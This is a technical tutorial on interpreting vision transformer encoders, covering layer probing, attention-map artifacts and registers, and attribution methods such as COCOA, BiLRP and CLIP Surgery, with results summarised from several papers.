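Suppose SigLIP 2, a vision-language encoder with 27 layers, supplies images to a language model that answers questions about warehouse shelves, and the system keeps confusing neighbouring boxes. The first layer to inspect is the one that feeds the language model. A natural second choice is around layer 15, where this encoder tracks objects best (51.4, against 45.3 at the output). If a probe separates the boxes at layer 15 but not at the connected layer, the encoder has lost the distinction by then. If it separates them at both, the next test is whether replacing the vectors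 on the boxes with the layer's average harms the answers more than doing the same at random positions. No difference would point to the language model as the source of the confusion.

Only the final pooled vector was trained to match text, so we can't infer what a middle layer such as layer 15 contains from a low similarity between its vectors and the phrase "the left box". A probe trained on labelled boxes avoids this problem.

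### Where to look first

In the table, "measured" means researchers tested the choice on an encoder of that type. "Inferred" means the choice follows from a neighbouring result, and anyone relying on it should check it with a sweep first.

| Question | Supervised | Self-supervised | Vision-language |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can the deployed head respond to? | The layer and token it takes as input (follows from the design) | The same | The same; for text queries, the final pooled vector |
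| What class is a familiar image? | Class token, last layer (measured) | Class token, last layer, in DINO (measured) | Class token, last layer, in CLIP (measured) |
| What class is an unfamiliar image? | Middle to late layers (measured) | Last layer, then the rest of the second half, in DINOv2 and DINOv3 (measured) | Second half of the network (inferred) |
| Which points match across images? | Patch tokens, layer 9 of 12 (measured) | Layer 9 of 12 in DINO, 11 in MAE (measured) | Layer 8 of 12 in CLIP (measured) |
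| Where does an object go in a video? | Patch tokens, layer 8 of 12 (measured) | Last or next-to-last layer in DINO and DINOv2-L (measured) | Layer 17 of 24 in CLIP-L, 15 of 27 in SigLIP 2, 32 of 50 in Perception Encoder (measured) |
| Is one thing left or right of another? | Middle layers (inferred) | Layers 11 to 20 of 24 in DINOv2-L (measured) | Layers 11 to 20 in SigLIP-L (measured) |
| What colour or texture does a patch have? | Early and middle layers (inferred) | Before the last layers in large models trained on hidden patches (inferred from the measured loss at the end) | Early and middle layers (inferred) |
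| What does printed text in the image say? | Middle layers (inferred, weakly) | Middle layers in DINOv2, which is poor at this throughout (measured) | Layer 47 of 50 in Perception Encoder (measured, with fine-tuning) |

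## When attention maps can be read and when they mislead

Viewing a chosen layer's attention takes almost no extra computation, because the network computes the weights anyway. An attention map also doesn't require a named output, which makes it tempting for self-supervised encoders. But the map is the same for every output. If a classifier gives a photograph 60% for "dog" and 30% for "cat", both scores come from the same attention weights, so the map can't show which patches favoured the dog.

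### How DINO made attention maps popular

In the last layer of a ViT-B/16, the class token has 197 attention weights in each attention head, one for itself and one for each of the 196 image patches. An attention map leaves out the class token's weight on itself and shows the other 196 on the patch grid, enlarged to cover the photograph. If the weights were uniform, each patch would get about 0.5%. Many papers average the maps from the layer's 12 heads into one. SigLIP has no class token, so the closest equivalent is the weights in its attention-pooling block.

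Caron and colleagues found that these maps outline objects in DINO, although its training used no labels. Separate attention heads picked out separate things, including a small flag and some partly hidden bushes. To measure this, the team kept the most attended patches until they held 60% of the attention, and compared the resulting mask $M$ with hand-drawn outlines $G$ of the objects:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|M\cap G|}{|M\cup G|}$$

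With small 12-layer models and 16-pixel patches, the overlap was 45.9% for DINO, 27.3% for a supervised encoder and 22.0% for a random baseline.

At 45.9% overlap, the attention map outlines objects only roughly, and that figure comes from the best attention head, which one can only pick by comparing the heads with hand-drawn masks. The experiment shows that DINO's attention follows objects, but it didn't test whether the embedding depends more on the attended patches than on the rest of the image. People usually assume it does when they offer such a map as an explanation.

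### Good vectors with bad maps

Walmer and colleagues averaged the class token's attention over 5,000 ImageNet images for the six encoders they compared. In DINO and MoCo-v3, the late layers' average attention formed blobs in the centre of the image, where photographers tend to put their subject. In MAE and BEiT, the attention heads covered more varied parts of the image, as one would expect of models that have to reconstruct all of it. In the supervised encoder and CLIP, the middle and late layers showed what the team calls sparse repeating patterns, a few bright patches with no apparent spatial meaning that recur across heads and layers.

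The class tokens of the supervised encoder and CLIP classify images best at the last layer, even though their attention maps have deteriorated by then. A poor map therefore doesn't mean the encoder is poor. Walmer's team suspects that by this depth the network has finished parsing the scene and is computing its final output.

The overlap between the best attention head's map and hand-drawn masks levelled off at around layers 3 to 6 in all six models. It then fell about halfway through the network in the supervised encoder and CLIP, just as the sparse patterns appeared. MoCo-v3, MAE and BEiT produced maps about as good as DINO's, so outlining objects is not unique to DINO. CLIP's early layers are a good place to start when looking for what it separates from the background. Its last layer is also worth checking with a different query, because the map averaged over all patch tokens improved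 greatly there.

The centred blobs also call for some caution. On ImageNet, a map that lit up the middle of every image would overlap with many objects. Comparing a map with the average map over the whole image set shows how much of it is a response to that particular image.

Other patches are bright because of their position relative to the patch attending to them, regardless of what they show. All six encoders contain attention heads in which each patch token attends to a neighbour in one fixed direction, such as the patch directly above. Walmer's team thinks a ViT needs these heads to detect that one thing lies next to another.

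### High-norm tokens and registers

Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023), in *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, traced many stray bright patches to high-norm tokens. They started from a puzzle: DINOv2's attention maps contain isolated bright spots that the original DINO's lack. In the largest DINOv2 model, which has 40 layers, the patch tokens at these spots had unusually long output vectors. The length, or norm, of a token is

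$$\lVert z\rVert_2=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_k z_k^2}$$

Most patch tokens had norms below 100, while 2.37% had norms above 150. These high-norm tokens emerged around layer 15, and only after a third of training. They occurred at patches that closely resembled their four neighbours, typically in plain backgrounds.

The team then tested what these tokens contain. A linear probe recovered a patch's position from 41.7% of ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of high-norm ones, and a probe that reconstructed the patch's pixels made larger errors on high-norm tokens (25.2 against 18.4). To test for information about the whole image, the team trained a classifier on one randomly chosen patch token per image. It identified the type of aircraft correctly 17.1% of the time from ordinary tokens and 79.1% from high-norm ones, close to the 87.3% it reached from the class token. The gap between ordinary and high-norm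 tokens was much smaller on ImageNet (65.8% against 69.0%).

Darcet's team concludes that the network learns to recognise patches that carry little useful information and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. If so, a bright spot over the sky in an attention map doesn't mean that the sky itself is important.

Registers give the network somewhere else to put this information. The network processes them alongside the patches in every layer and discards them at the end. Training with registers eliminated the long patch vectors in DINOv2, OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and the supervised DeiT-III. One register was enough to clear the visible spots, but the team used four, which add less than 2% to the computation. LOST, an algorithm that finds objects without labels, correctly located an object in 35.3% of images using DINOv2 without registers and 55.4% with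 them. For OpenCLIP, the score fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%. *ViT-5* (2026), a redesign of the vision transformer, includes four registers by default.

### Bright patches without long vectors

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, reproduced the main results on the largest DINOv2 but found that patches that take a disproportionate share of the attention should be distinguished from patches whose token vectors have large norms. The two nearly always coincide in the largest DINOv2, but in DINOv2-L a patch can dominate the attention map without having a large norm. A normal-looking plot of norms therefore doesn't rule out artifacts in the attention map.

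Model size doesn't reliably predict high-norm tokens either. Among DINOv2 models, Darcet's team found them only in the three largest. Baxevanakis and colleagues found them in OpenCLIP-B and even in DeiT3-S, a small supervised encoder, but not in DINO or DINOv2-B. OpenCLIP-B had at least as many as the much larger OpenCLIP-H.

They also repeated the content tests on four models, flagging the 2% of tokens with the highest norms in each model. The first number in each cell is for ordinary tokens and the second is for flagged ones.

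| Model | Position accuracy (%) | Pixel error | ImageNet accuracy from one token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-G | 45.5, 7.6 | 337, 926 | 50.0, 68.3 |
| OpenCLIP-B | 6.8, 8.2 | 573, 984 | 59.2, 69.5 |
| DeiT3-M | 7.5, 7.1 | 801, 1,506 | 69.2, 79.0 |
| DINOv2-S | 28.1, 19.2 | 383, 522 | 55.6, 57.0 |

Baxevanakis and colleagues read this as support for the original account in smaller models. The pixel errors and ImageNet scores support that reading for OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, but the position test barely supports it. In OpenCLIP-B, exact position was predicted slightly more accurately from the flagged tokens than from the ordinary ones, though the average error was larger.

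The 2% rule always flags some tokens, even in DINOv2-S, which has no visible outliers. The flagged tokens in that model are just the longest of an ordinary population. They still did worse on position and pixels, so those two tests can't identify a true outlier on their own. The classification test separates the cases better, with a gap of 1.4 points in DINOv2-S and about 10 to 18 points in the other models.

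### Moving the outliers without retraining

Most people who inspect an encoder can't retrain it with registers. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) shows how to add one to a model that has already been trained. In OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, unusually long vectors appear at a few outlier patches after the layer 6 MLP, and the class token's attention to those patches rises immediately afterwards. Fewer than ten of that MLP's hidden units had consistently high values at these patches.

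To find such units, which Jiang's team calls register neurons, one averages every unit's value over the outlier positions in many images and keeps the highest few (ten for OpenCLIP). The next step is to append an empty token $r$ to the input. For each register neuron $n$, whose value at token $i$ is $h_{i,n}$, the program then makes two changes while the network runs:

$$h_{r,n}\leftarrow\max_i h_{i,n},\qquad h_{i,n}\leftarrow 0\ \text{ for every other token } i$$

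Moving the units' values to the extra token made the long vector form there, outside the image, and left OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet unchanged. Setting the units to zero without moving their values cut accuracy by about 20%, so the network needs whatever the outliers do.

Jiang and colleagues also moved outliers onto chosen patches. CLIP misclassifies many photographs when someone writes a wrong name on the object, and this attack worked on 50.5% of a set of about 1,000 such images. Moving the outliers onto the writing cut this to 7.5%, about the same as blanking out the writing's pixels. This is stronger evidence than the probes because it shows that turning a token into an outlier stops its local content from affecting the classification.

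For DINOv2, test-time registers raised LOST's object discovery score from 32.2% to 53.8%, nearly as high as the 56.2% reached with trained registers. For OpenCLIP, they barely changed the LOST score but raised the attention map's overlap with object masks from 34.7% to 40.0%. DINOv2's overlap was lower with trained registers than without them (33.9% against 38.3%), although the model with registers classified more pixels correctly. The two DINOv2 models came from separate training runs, so registers may not be the cause of these differences. Still, a map that looks cleaner doesn't necessarily fit the object better.

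SigLIP 2 needs test-time registers most. Its public versions have no trained registers, and *Taming Outlier Tokens in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) found that its outliers are substantially more severe than DINOv2's. Adding one test-time register left a second set of outliers, so the procedure had to be run again on the result.

### What registers contain

Baxevanakis and colleagues found that registers add little to what the class token already provides. A classifier for DINOv2-B that used the class token and the average patch token scored 85.1% on ImageNet, and 84.9% when it also used the registers.

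Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, argue that registers carry high-level concepts, while high-norm patches carry texture and background. They trained sparse autoencoders on both kinds of token at layer 8 of DINOv2-S and switched off the five most active features for each image. This reduced the similarity between the original and altered representations by 48.17% for registers and 0.31% for high-norm patches.

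The contrast is less informative than it looks, because switching off the five least active register features did nearly as much damage (47.05%). The effect therefore has little to do with which concepts the features represent. Replacing one of the four registers with its average barely mattered, but replacing two caused a collapse. Varma's team takes this to mean that registers stabilise the whole computation. That part of their account is better supported than the part about texture, which rests on the top 2.37% of patch tokens in DINOv2-S, the model in which Baxevanakis and colleagues found no true outliers.

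### Training attention heads to specialise

Registers remove stray spots but leave another problem. In DINOv2 with registers, many attention heads have similar maps centred on the middle of the image. Nozawa, Lin and Ng (2026), in *Training Vision Transformers to Focus*, tried to change this during training. Their program draws a random box $b$ in each image $x$ and selects the attention heads that attend most to the patches inside it. It switches off the student's other attention heads in the last layer and trains the student to match the teacher's output for the cropped box alone:

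$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{in}}=-\frac1B\sum_x P_t(x_{\text{crop}})^{\top}\log P_s(x;\,b)$$

where $B$ is the number of images in the batch. A second loss does the reverse. The teacher sees the image with the box masked, and the student uses the attention heads that attend outside it.

Together, the two losses raised the overlap with object masks from 63.7% to 67.3% in a large ViT trained on ImageNet, but made classification slightly worse. Neither loss helped much alone. With only the second, a bright artifact appeared in the top-left patch even though the model had registers, so registers don't always prevent artifacts.

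This training makes the attention maps cleaner, and it should also make them better evidence of what each attention head contributes. A head that attends to a region has to pass on information about that region, or the student can't match the teacher. Nozawa and colleagues didn't test this by masking patches.

### Why a bright patch may contribute nothing

The case against attention as an explanation begins with the formula for what the class token receives in a layer:

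$$z'_{\text{cls}}=z_{\text{cls}}+\sum_{h}W_h\sum_j a^{h}_{j}\,v^{h}_{j}$$

In attention head $h$, $a^h_j$ is the weight on token $j$, $v^h_j$ is that token's value vector, and $W_h$ maps the weighted sum of value vectors back to the token's full size. An attention map shows only $a^h_j$. Suppose one patch has a weight of 0.30 and a value vector of length 0.1, and another has a weight of 0.02 and a value vector of length 4. Their contributions before $W_h$ have lengths 0.03 and 0.08, so the second patch contributes more, even though it looks almost black in the map.

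Darcet and colleagues noticed that OpenCLIP's outliers stand out clearly in the queries and keys but vanish in the values. The outliers can therefore attract a lot of attention and pass on very little. Neither kind of register helped LOST on OpenCLIP, probably because Darcet's team ran LOST on the values, where the outliers vanish.

The first term of the formula, $z_{\text{cls}}$, is the residual path. By the last layer it holds everything the class token gathered in earlier layers, none of which appears in the last layer's map. The patches have also exchanged information by then. In Huang and Chang's counting network, the token on a single shape already carried information about the total number of shapes, so attention to that patch was partly attention to the other shapes. After the last attention step, an MLP and a head process the class token, and they may amplify one contribution and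 suppress another.

Attention rollout is meant to account for earlier layers by combining the attention matrices of all layers, but it still treats raw weights as contributions. *There is More to Attention* (2025) recounts the wider dispute over whether attention explains predictions. Jain and Wallace objected in 2019 that one can often shuffle attention weights without changing the prediction. Bibal and colleagues replied in 2022 that attention can still help explain a model's behaviour without fully explaining it. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, argues that raw attention gives a partial view of how information flows and need not match importance.

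Attention maps are informative in a few cases. A weight close to zero means that the attention head can pass on almost nothing from that token in that layer. Attention can also locate objects in encoders where someone has checked it against segmentation masks. Once the outliers are excluded, the ranking of the remaining patches can be useful too. *SinkPruner* (2026) found that in the image encoder of a multimodal language model, the attention peaks coincided with high-norm background patches, while the most attended of the other patches showed distinctive local detail. None of this supports the usual claim that the model gave its answer because of the bright patches. Testing that claim requires changing the patches and checking whether the answer changes.

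### Checking an attention map

1. **Plot the norms.** Compute the length of every patch token at the output, before the final normalisation, which would hide the differences. Use a few hundred images from the place of use, and look for a second hump in the distribution.
2. **Flag the top 2%.** With 196 patches, that is about four per image on average. Add up the attention they receive. If there is no second hump, treat the flags as arbitrary, and look separately for patches that take a large share of attention without a long vector.
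3. **Compare layers and attention heads.** Draw each attention head separately at an early layer, a middle one and the last. A patch that stays bright on unrelated images probably reflects the network's habits.
4. **Multiply by the values.** Redraw the map with $\lVert W_h\,a^h_j v^h_j\rVert$ in place of $a^h_j$. Spots that disappear were contributing little.
5. **Repeat with registers.** A test-time register keeps the same weights and so gives the cleaner comparison. A version with trained registers is a different model.
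6. **Mask the highlighted patches.** Blank out the set $A$ of bright patches and record the change in the output $f$. Then blank out random sets $R$ of the same size and compare:

$$\text{effect}(A)=\big[f(x)-f(x_{\setminus A})\big]-\operatorname{mean}_{R}\big[f(x)-f(x_{\setminus R})\big]$$

For a self-supervised encoder, $f$ can be the output of a probe or the similarity between the embeddings before and after masking.

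The best map to start with depends on the encoder. The suggestions for SigLIP 2 and DINOv3 are inferences from related models.

| Encoder | Map to try first | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | layers 3 to 6 | sparse patterns later on, outliers even in small models |
| CLIP | layers 3 to 6, or the patch-token average in the last layer | high weights on tokens that pass on little |
| SigLIP 2 | the pooling block, with test-time registers | severe outliers |
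| DINO | last layer, each attention head separately | mistaking a bias towards the centre for object detection |
| DINOv2, DINOv3 | last layer of a version with registers | similar maps in many attention heads |
| MAE | layer 3 onwards, each attention head separately | attention heads that differ widely |

Checks of attention maps on ordinary photographs may not carry over to other images. In *Randomized-MLP Regularization Improves Domain Adaptation and Interpretability in DINOv2*, Valdivia Ortega, Lamm and colleagues (2025) found that DINOv2-S often attends to the empty areas of retinal scans, although its attention maps look clean on photographs. They measured the correlation between a patch token having a norm in the top 25% and the patch lying on a layer of the retina. It was −0.13 for DINOv2-S and −0.19 for a version with registers, with a wide spread in both cases. Ordinary fine-tuning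 on eye images raised it to 0.19, and their own method raised it to 0.21.

An attention map for such a scan might highlight the dark area above the retina. Blanking the pixels there tests whether the model relies on something in that area, such as a mark left by the scanner. If this lowers the predicted probability of disease more than blanking random patches does, the model may have learned a shortcut. If the probability doesn't change, the model may still use the patch to store information. To test this, one can leave the pixels intact and replace the patch's token, halfway through the network, with that layer's average vector. If that lowers the probability when blanking the pixels did not, the patch was holding information from elsewhere in the scan, and the map can't show where it came from.

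## Making heat maps for an encoder that has no class output

A heat map, unlike an attention map, explains one number, $g(x)$, that the model computes from an image $x$. An attribution method divides $g(x)$ among the pixels or patches, and the heat map shows each one's share over the image.

Without a class score to explain, the inspector has to build $g$ from the whole embedding, because a map of what raised a single number in, say, a DINO embedding would be of no use. There are several sensible ways to do this, and they can give very different maps of the same image.

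### How attribution methods divide a number

Integrated Gradients starts from a blank image $\bar x$, turns it gradually into $x$, and adds up how strongly $g$ responds to each pixel on the way:

$$a_i=(x_i-\bar x_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial g(\bar x+\alpha(x-\bar x))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The shares add up to $g(x)-g(\bar x)$. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the value of $g$ back through the network, splitting each unit's share among the units that fed it, roughly in proportion to their contributions. Grad-CAM uses gradients only as weights for the activation maps of a late layer. RISE needs no gradients. It hides parts of the image with thousands of random masks, records $g$ for each, and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that left $g$ high.

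All these methods work with any $g$ that is a single number, so the choice of $g$ is separate from the choice of method.

### Choosing the number

The most familiar choice is the score of a head, $g(x)=w\cdot f(x)+b$, where $f(x)$ is the embedding. If a hospital's system already has a head that scores disease, that score is the one to explain. If there is no head, the inspector can train one, but this requires labels, and the inspector must choose in advance what the head will score.

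Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022), in *Label-Free Explainability for Unsupervised Models*, proposed a number that needs no labels. They make a map for every coordinate of the embedding and add the maps up, weighting each by the coordinate's own value, so that inactive coordinates contribute nothing. For attribution methods that are linear in $g$, which most are, this is the same as making a single map for

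$$g_x(\tilde x)=\langle f(x),f(\tilde x)\rangle$$

Here $f(x)$ is the fixed embedding of the original image, and $\tilde x$ is the image that the attribution method alters. If the method's shares add up to $g$ apart from a constant, as they do in Integrated Gradients, then the label-free shares add up to $\lVert f(x)\rVert^2$ apart from a constant. RELAX, by Wickstrøm and colleagues, is a similar method that uses cosine similarity and random masks.

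A label-free heat map shows which pixels an image's embedding depends on. It reflects everything the encoder records, including the background and lighting. If the embeddings of all images share a large common component, much of the map will show which pixels contribute to that component, rather than what is specific to this image.

Lin, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Corpus Attribution for Explaining Representations*, removed the common part by subtraction. Their method, COCOA, takes a reference set $\mathcal C$ (the corpus) and a contrast set $\mathcal F$ (the foil), and explains how much more similar the image is to the first than to the second:

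$$g(x)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal C|}\sum_{c\in\mathcal C}\cos\big(f(x),f(c)\big)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal F|}\sum_{v\in\mathcal F}\cos\big(f(x),f(v)\big)$$

COCOA scores an image by taking the dot product of its embedding, scaled to length 1, with a fixed direction that points from the average embedding of the contrast images to that of the reference images. This in effect builds a linear head from two averages. One reference image can be enough, and using more than 20 hardly changes the results. The contrast set was 1,500 random training images.

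The reference set doesn't have to match the image. For example, a map can show which parts of a dog photograph make it resemble cats, which a label-free map can't do. In one test on SimCLR, a self-supervised encoder, the reference was an upright photograph of a spaniel. Flipped, cropped and grey versions of the photograph all gave maps centred on the dog's face. When the photograph was rotated by 90 degrees, a classifier built on the encoder classified it as a llama, and the map shifted to the dog's body.

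COCOA always produces a map, even if the encoder has learned nothing about the reference set. Lin and colleagues call this the method's fundamental limitation. A sensible precaution is to compute $g$ for new images of both kinds first, and to make the map only if $g$ separates them.

### Two maps of one image

Suppose an encoder outputs just two numbers, the first of which rises with vegetation and the second with fur. A photograph has two patches, a dog and some grass. The dog patch adds $(1,3)$ to the embedding and the grass patch adds $(4,0)$, so the embedding is $(5,3)$. The average reference direction, from photographs of dogs, is $(0.6,0.8)$, and the average contrast direction, from landscapes, is $(1,0)$. The difference is $(-0.4,0.8)$. Leaving out COCOA's division by the embedding's length, each patch's share is the dot product of its contribution with the direction explained:

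| Number explained | Direction | Dog patch | Grass patch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to itself | (5, 3) | 14 | 20 | 34 |
| Dogs minus landscapes | (−0.4, 0.8) | 2.0 | −1.6 | 0.4 |

The label-free map is brightest on the grass, while the contrastive map is bright on the dog and negative on the grass. Each map is exactly right for the number it explains, but neither shows that the encoder "looks at" the dog or the grass. A caption that says only "heat map of DINO" therefore leaves out the most important fact, which is the number the map explains.

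### Explaining why two images are similar

Image search and duplicate detection depend on the similarity of two embeddings, $f(x)\cdot f(x')$. One can hold the second image fixed and map the first, but that map can't show which part of one image matched which part of the other. Eberle, Büttner and colleagues (2020), in *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models*, divided the similarity among pairs of locations instead. Their method, BiLRP, runs LRP once for each embedding coordinate $m$ on each image, then multiplies and adds:

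$$R_{ii'}=\sum_{m}\text{LRP}_i(f_m,x)\cdot\text{LRP}_{i'}(f_m,x')$$

$R_{ii'}$ is the joint contribution of location $i$ in the first image and location $i'$ in the second to the similarity. In the example above, let the second photograph show a dog on sand, where the dog contributes $(0,2)$ and the sand $(1,0)$. The two dogs get 6, the grass and the sand get 4, the first dog and the sand get 1, and the grass and the second dog get 0. These add up to 11, the similarity of $(5,3)$ and $(1,2)$.

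The sum is exact for networks of simple rectifier units without bias terms. Vision transformers have biases, normalisation and attention, so the total needs to be checked for them. A 768-number embedding also requires 1,536 LRP maps per pair of images. Eberle's team reduced this computation by projecting the embedding onto 100 random directions.

A test of BiLRP used a small network trained to count matching digits between two six-digit sequences, which it did almost perfectly. Only the matching digits affect the count, so the right explanation is known. BiLRP came closer to it than three simpler methods. One of them, BiLRP with its tuning parameter set to zero, also found most matches but added spurious negative contributions.

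On VGG-16, an older supervised network, some matches were sensible, such as the eyes of two birds, but others were surprising. The network matched a horse's muzzle to a sheep's head, and part of the similarity between frames of a football video came from the corner flag. For pairs of faces, the BiLRP map covered only the eyes or nose at layer 31 but much more at layer 17, so the team suspected that the last layer had lost information needed to tell people apart. They tested this with a classifier that had to recognise 605 people, which scored 62% from layer 17 and 19% from layer 31.

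*The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024) uses BiLRP to look for shortcuts in newer encoders, including CLIP and SimCLR.

### How the head changes the map

Many studies train a linear head on a frozen encoder, make heat maps of its class scores, and treat the maps as evidence about the encoder. In *How to Probe*, Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025) measured how much such maps depend on the head. They used ResNet-50 networks pretrained on class labels, with CLIP, or with one of three self-supervised methods, MoCo v2, BYOL or DINO. (BYOL, like DINO, trains one copy of a network to match another.) They froze each network and trained two linear heads on it to classify ImageNet images.

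One head used the usual cross-entropy loss. The other used binary cross-entropy, which treats each class as a separate yes-or-no question:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{BCE}}=-\sum_c\big[t_c\log\sigma(y_c)+(1-t_c)\log(1-\sigma(y_c))\big]$$

where $y_c$ is the score for class $c$, $t_c$ is 1 for the right class and 0 otherwise, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability.

Their main test was the grid pointing game. It joins images of different classes into one large image, explains the score of one class, and measures what share of the positive contributions $A_i^+$ falls in the right cell $R$:

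$$s=\frac{\sum_{i\in R}A_i^{+}}{\sum_i A_i^{+}}$$

With LRP as the attribution method, the shares in percent were:

| Pretraining | Cross-entropy head | Binary cross-entropy head |
|---|---|---|
| Class labels | 9 | 32 |
| MoCo v2 | 50 | 80 |
| BYOL | 48 | 66 |
| DINO | 52 | 92 |
| CLIP | 19 | 51 |

The two heads classified about equally well. For the supervised and self-supervised networks, accuracy differed by less than one percentage point.

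Gairola and colleagues trace the difference to a freedom in the cross-entropy loss. The softmax ignores any amount $\delta$ added to every class score, so one can add the same vector $\Delta$ to the weights of every class without changing a single probability:

$$\frac{e^{(w_c+\Delta)\cdot z}}{\sum_k e^{(w_k+\Delta)\cdot z}}=\frac{e^{w_c\cdot z}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot z}}$$

Adding the same vector to every class's weights can change the heat map without changing the probabilities. In the two-patch photograph, a head with dog weights $(0,1)$ gives the dog patch 3 and the grass patch 0. Adding $(2,0)$ to every class's weights raises all class scores by 10, so the probabilities stay the same, but the dog patch gets 5 and the grass patch gets 8. Gairola's team built two such equivalent heads for a real network, and one scored 65.7% on the grid test while the other scored 11.9%.

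Binary cross-entropy removes this freedom because it penalises high scores for wrong classes. Another possible fix, which needs no retraining, is to explain $w_c$ minus the average weight vector of all classes. The subtraction cancels $\Delta$, so equivalent linear heads give the same map.

The gains were smaller for vision transformers. With Chefer and colleagues' attribution method for attention layers, the grid score rose from 34% to 50% for a supervised ViT-B/16, from 31% to 43% for DINO, and from 48% to 52% for MoCo-v3. The test on single photographs measured how much of the map fell inside a box around the object. With the same method, the gain was only 1.5 to 2.3 points for objects whose boxes covered less than a quarter of the image. The head therefore matters most when one picture contains several classes.

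With a new head, attention rollout's grid score on ViTs rose by 0.4 to 4.8 points, which is odd because the method multiplies the encoder's attention matrices, and a new head can't alter those. Perhaps the two heads led to different selections of test images. Whatever the cause, gains of this size with other methods should be treated with caution.

There were other exceptions. On ordinary self-supervised ResNets, Grad-CAM and the product of input and gradient didn't improve consistently on the grid test. Another test deleted the least important pixels first and measured how long the class probability held up. In that test, binary cross-entropy gave consistently more stable results on ordinary networks only with LRP. It also made LRP maps more concentrated for all three self-supervised networks, but made Grad-CAM maps more diffuse for MoCo v2 and BYOL.

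Depth mattered as well. The team replaced the linear head with two- and three-layer heads built from B-cos layers, which scale each output by how well the input aligns with the weights. This pushes the weights to align with the patterns that matter for the class. With Integrated Gradients, going from a linear head to three B-cos layers had these effects:

| Encoder | Accuracy (%) | Grid score (%) |
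|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 66.9 to 71.3 | 69 to 83 |
| BYOL | 69.3 to 72.1 | 83 to 85 |
| DINO | 70.6 to 73.1 | 70 to 89 |

Ordinary multi-layer heads also raised accuracy but tended to lower the grid score on ImageNet, so depth alone doesn't produce better-localised maps.

All these maps depend on both the encoder and the head, so a diffuse map from a DINO probe is weak evidence that DINO's features are diffuse. A ranking of encoders by their maps may likewise reflect differences between the heads. In the LRP table, DINO leads BYOL by 4 points with one loss and by 26 with the other. A fair comparison has to use the same kind of head, loss and attribution method for every encoder, and preferably repeat the test with more than one of each.

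An auditor who retrained a hospital's head with binary cross-entropy to get neater maps would be examining a different model. The new head's map could be clean while the head in use still depends on the background.

### Why CLIP's maps can highlight the background

For a vision-language encoder, $g$ is usually the similarity between the image and a text prompt. COCOA also works here, with text prompts in place of reference images. Lin's team found that the heat map highlighted the mountain when they contrasted "a photo of a mountain" with "a photo of clouds", and the clouds when they swapped the prompts.

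A method that takes less compute compares the text's vector with every patch token in the last layer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Explainability of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training*, showed that in CLIP this tends to give a reversed map, with higher values on the background than on the object. They scaled each map from 0 to 1 and subtracted the background's average value from the object's. The difference was negative for all five CLIP encoders on all four image sets. For ViT-B/16 on PASCAL VOC 2012, a standard set of images with outlined objects, it was −19.9 percentage points. Grad-CAM was only slightly better, at −14.5.

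CLIP's training does not require individual patch tokens to match text. Li's team found that tokens in the last layer often attend to regions with a different meaning from their own. For example, a token on a dog may attend mostly to the background, so its output represents the background.

Their method, CLIP Surgery, changes how the network computes attention when it makes the map:

$$\text{softmax}(s\,QK^{\top})V\quad\longrightarrow\quad\text{softmax}(s\,VV^{\top})V$$

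$Q$, $K$ and $V$ hold the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $s$ is a scaling factor. The new version keeps the network's weights but makes each token attend to tokens whose values resemble its own, so a dog patch gathers information mainly from other dog patches.

Replacing attention in several layers at once gave the later layers inputs they weren't trained to handle, and the map was again reversed. Li's team therefore leaves the original network unchanged and, from layer 7 on, collects the outputs of the altered attention in a second path. This path leaves out the MLPs, whose outputs often matched the right text no better than a wrong text.

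The second part of CLIP Surgery deals with stray bright spots. Li and colleagues noticed that similar spots appear even when the text is empty, so they can't have much to do with the word in the query. The method subtracts what the patch has in common with all the texts in a list. The published procedure works coordinate by coordinate, but it simplifies to

$$S_{it}=p_i\cdot(y_t-\bar y)$$

where $p_i$ is the vector of patch $i$, $y_t$ is the vector of text $t$, and $\bar y$ is an average of all the texts' vectors that gives more weight to texts that match the image. If there is only one text, the empty string takes the place of $\bar y$. This is the same idea as COCOA's contrast set, and it has the same consequence: the map for "dog" depends on which other words are in the list.

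On VOC 2012 with ViT-B/16, the overlap between the map and the object's outline was 17.4% for plain CLIP, 31.7% for a version of LRP, 48.5% for ECLIP (which needs extra training) and 55.8% for CLIP Surgery. Most of the improvement comes from the change in attention. On the PASCAL Context dataset, changing the last layer alone raised the contrast between object and background from −16.7 to 29.1. The complete change to attention raised it to 31.2, and subtracting the average text then raised it to 34.3.

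These scores show that CLIP Surgery finds objects well, but not that it explains CLIP's output, because the similarity score still comes from the original network while the map comes from an altered computation beside it. If CLIP recognises boats largely by the water around them, a map from a method developed to score well on outlines of boats might not show this. CLIP Surgery is therefore a good choice for locating what a text refers to, but a poor choice for ruling out shortcuts like this one.

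CLIP Surgery is still in use. Betti, Ricke and colleagues (2026) chose it over Grad-CAM in *What's in an Earth Embedding?* to study encoders that turn map coordinates into vectors. But results from small models may not carry over to large ones. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) examines MaskCLIP, a related method that uses the last layer's value vectors as descriptions of their patches. It suggests that in a 32-layer CLIP-type model, these vectors already contain a mix of information from across the image, which makes MaskCLIP unreliable. CLIP Surgery also depends on the value vectors keeping some local meaning, so it may have the same problem.

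### Matching words to patches

A map with one value per patch can't show which word a patch matched. For the caption "a dog beside a bicycle", both objects may be highlighted even if the model has confused them. *Integrated Jacobians*, a method by Möller and colleagues, scores every pair of a word and a patch. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025) notes that this method is related to BiLRP, since both multiply two tables of contributions, one for each input. They differ in how they compute those contributions.

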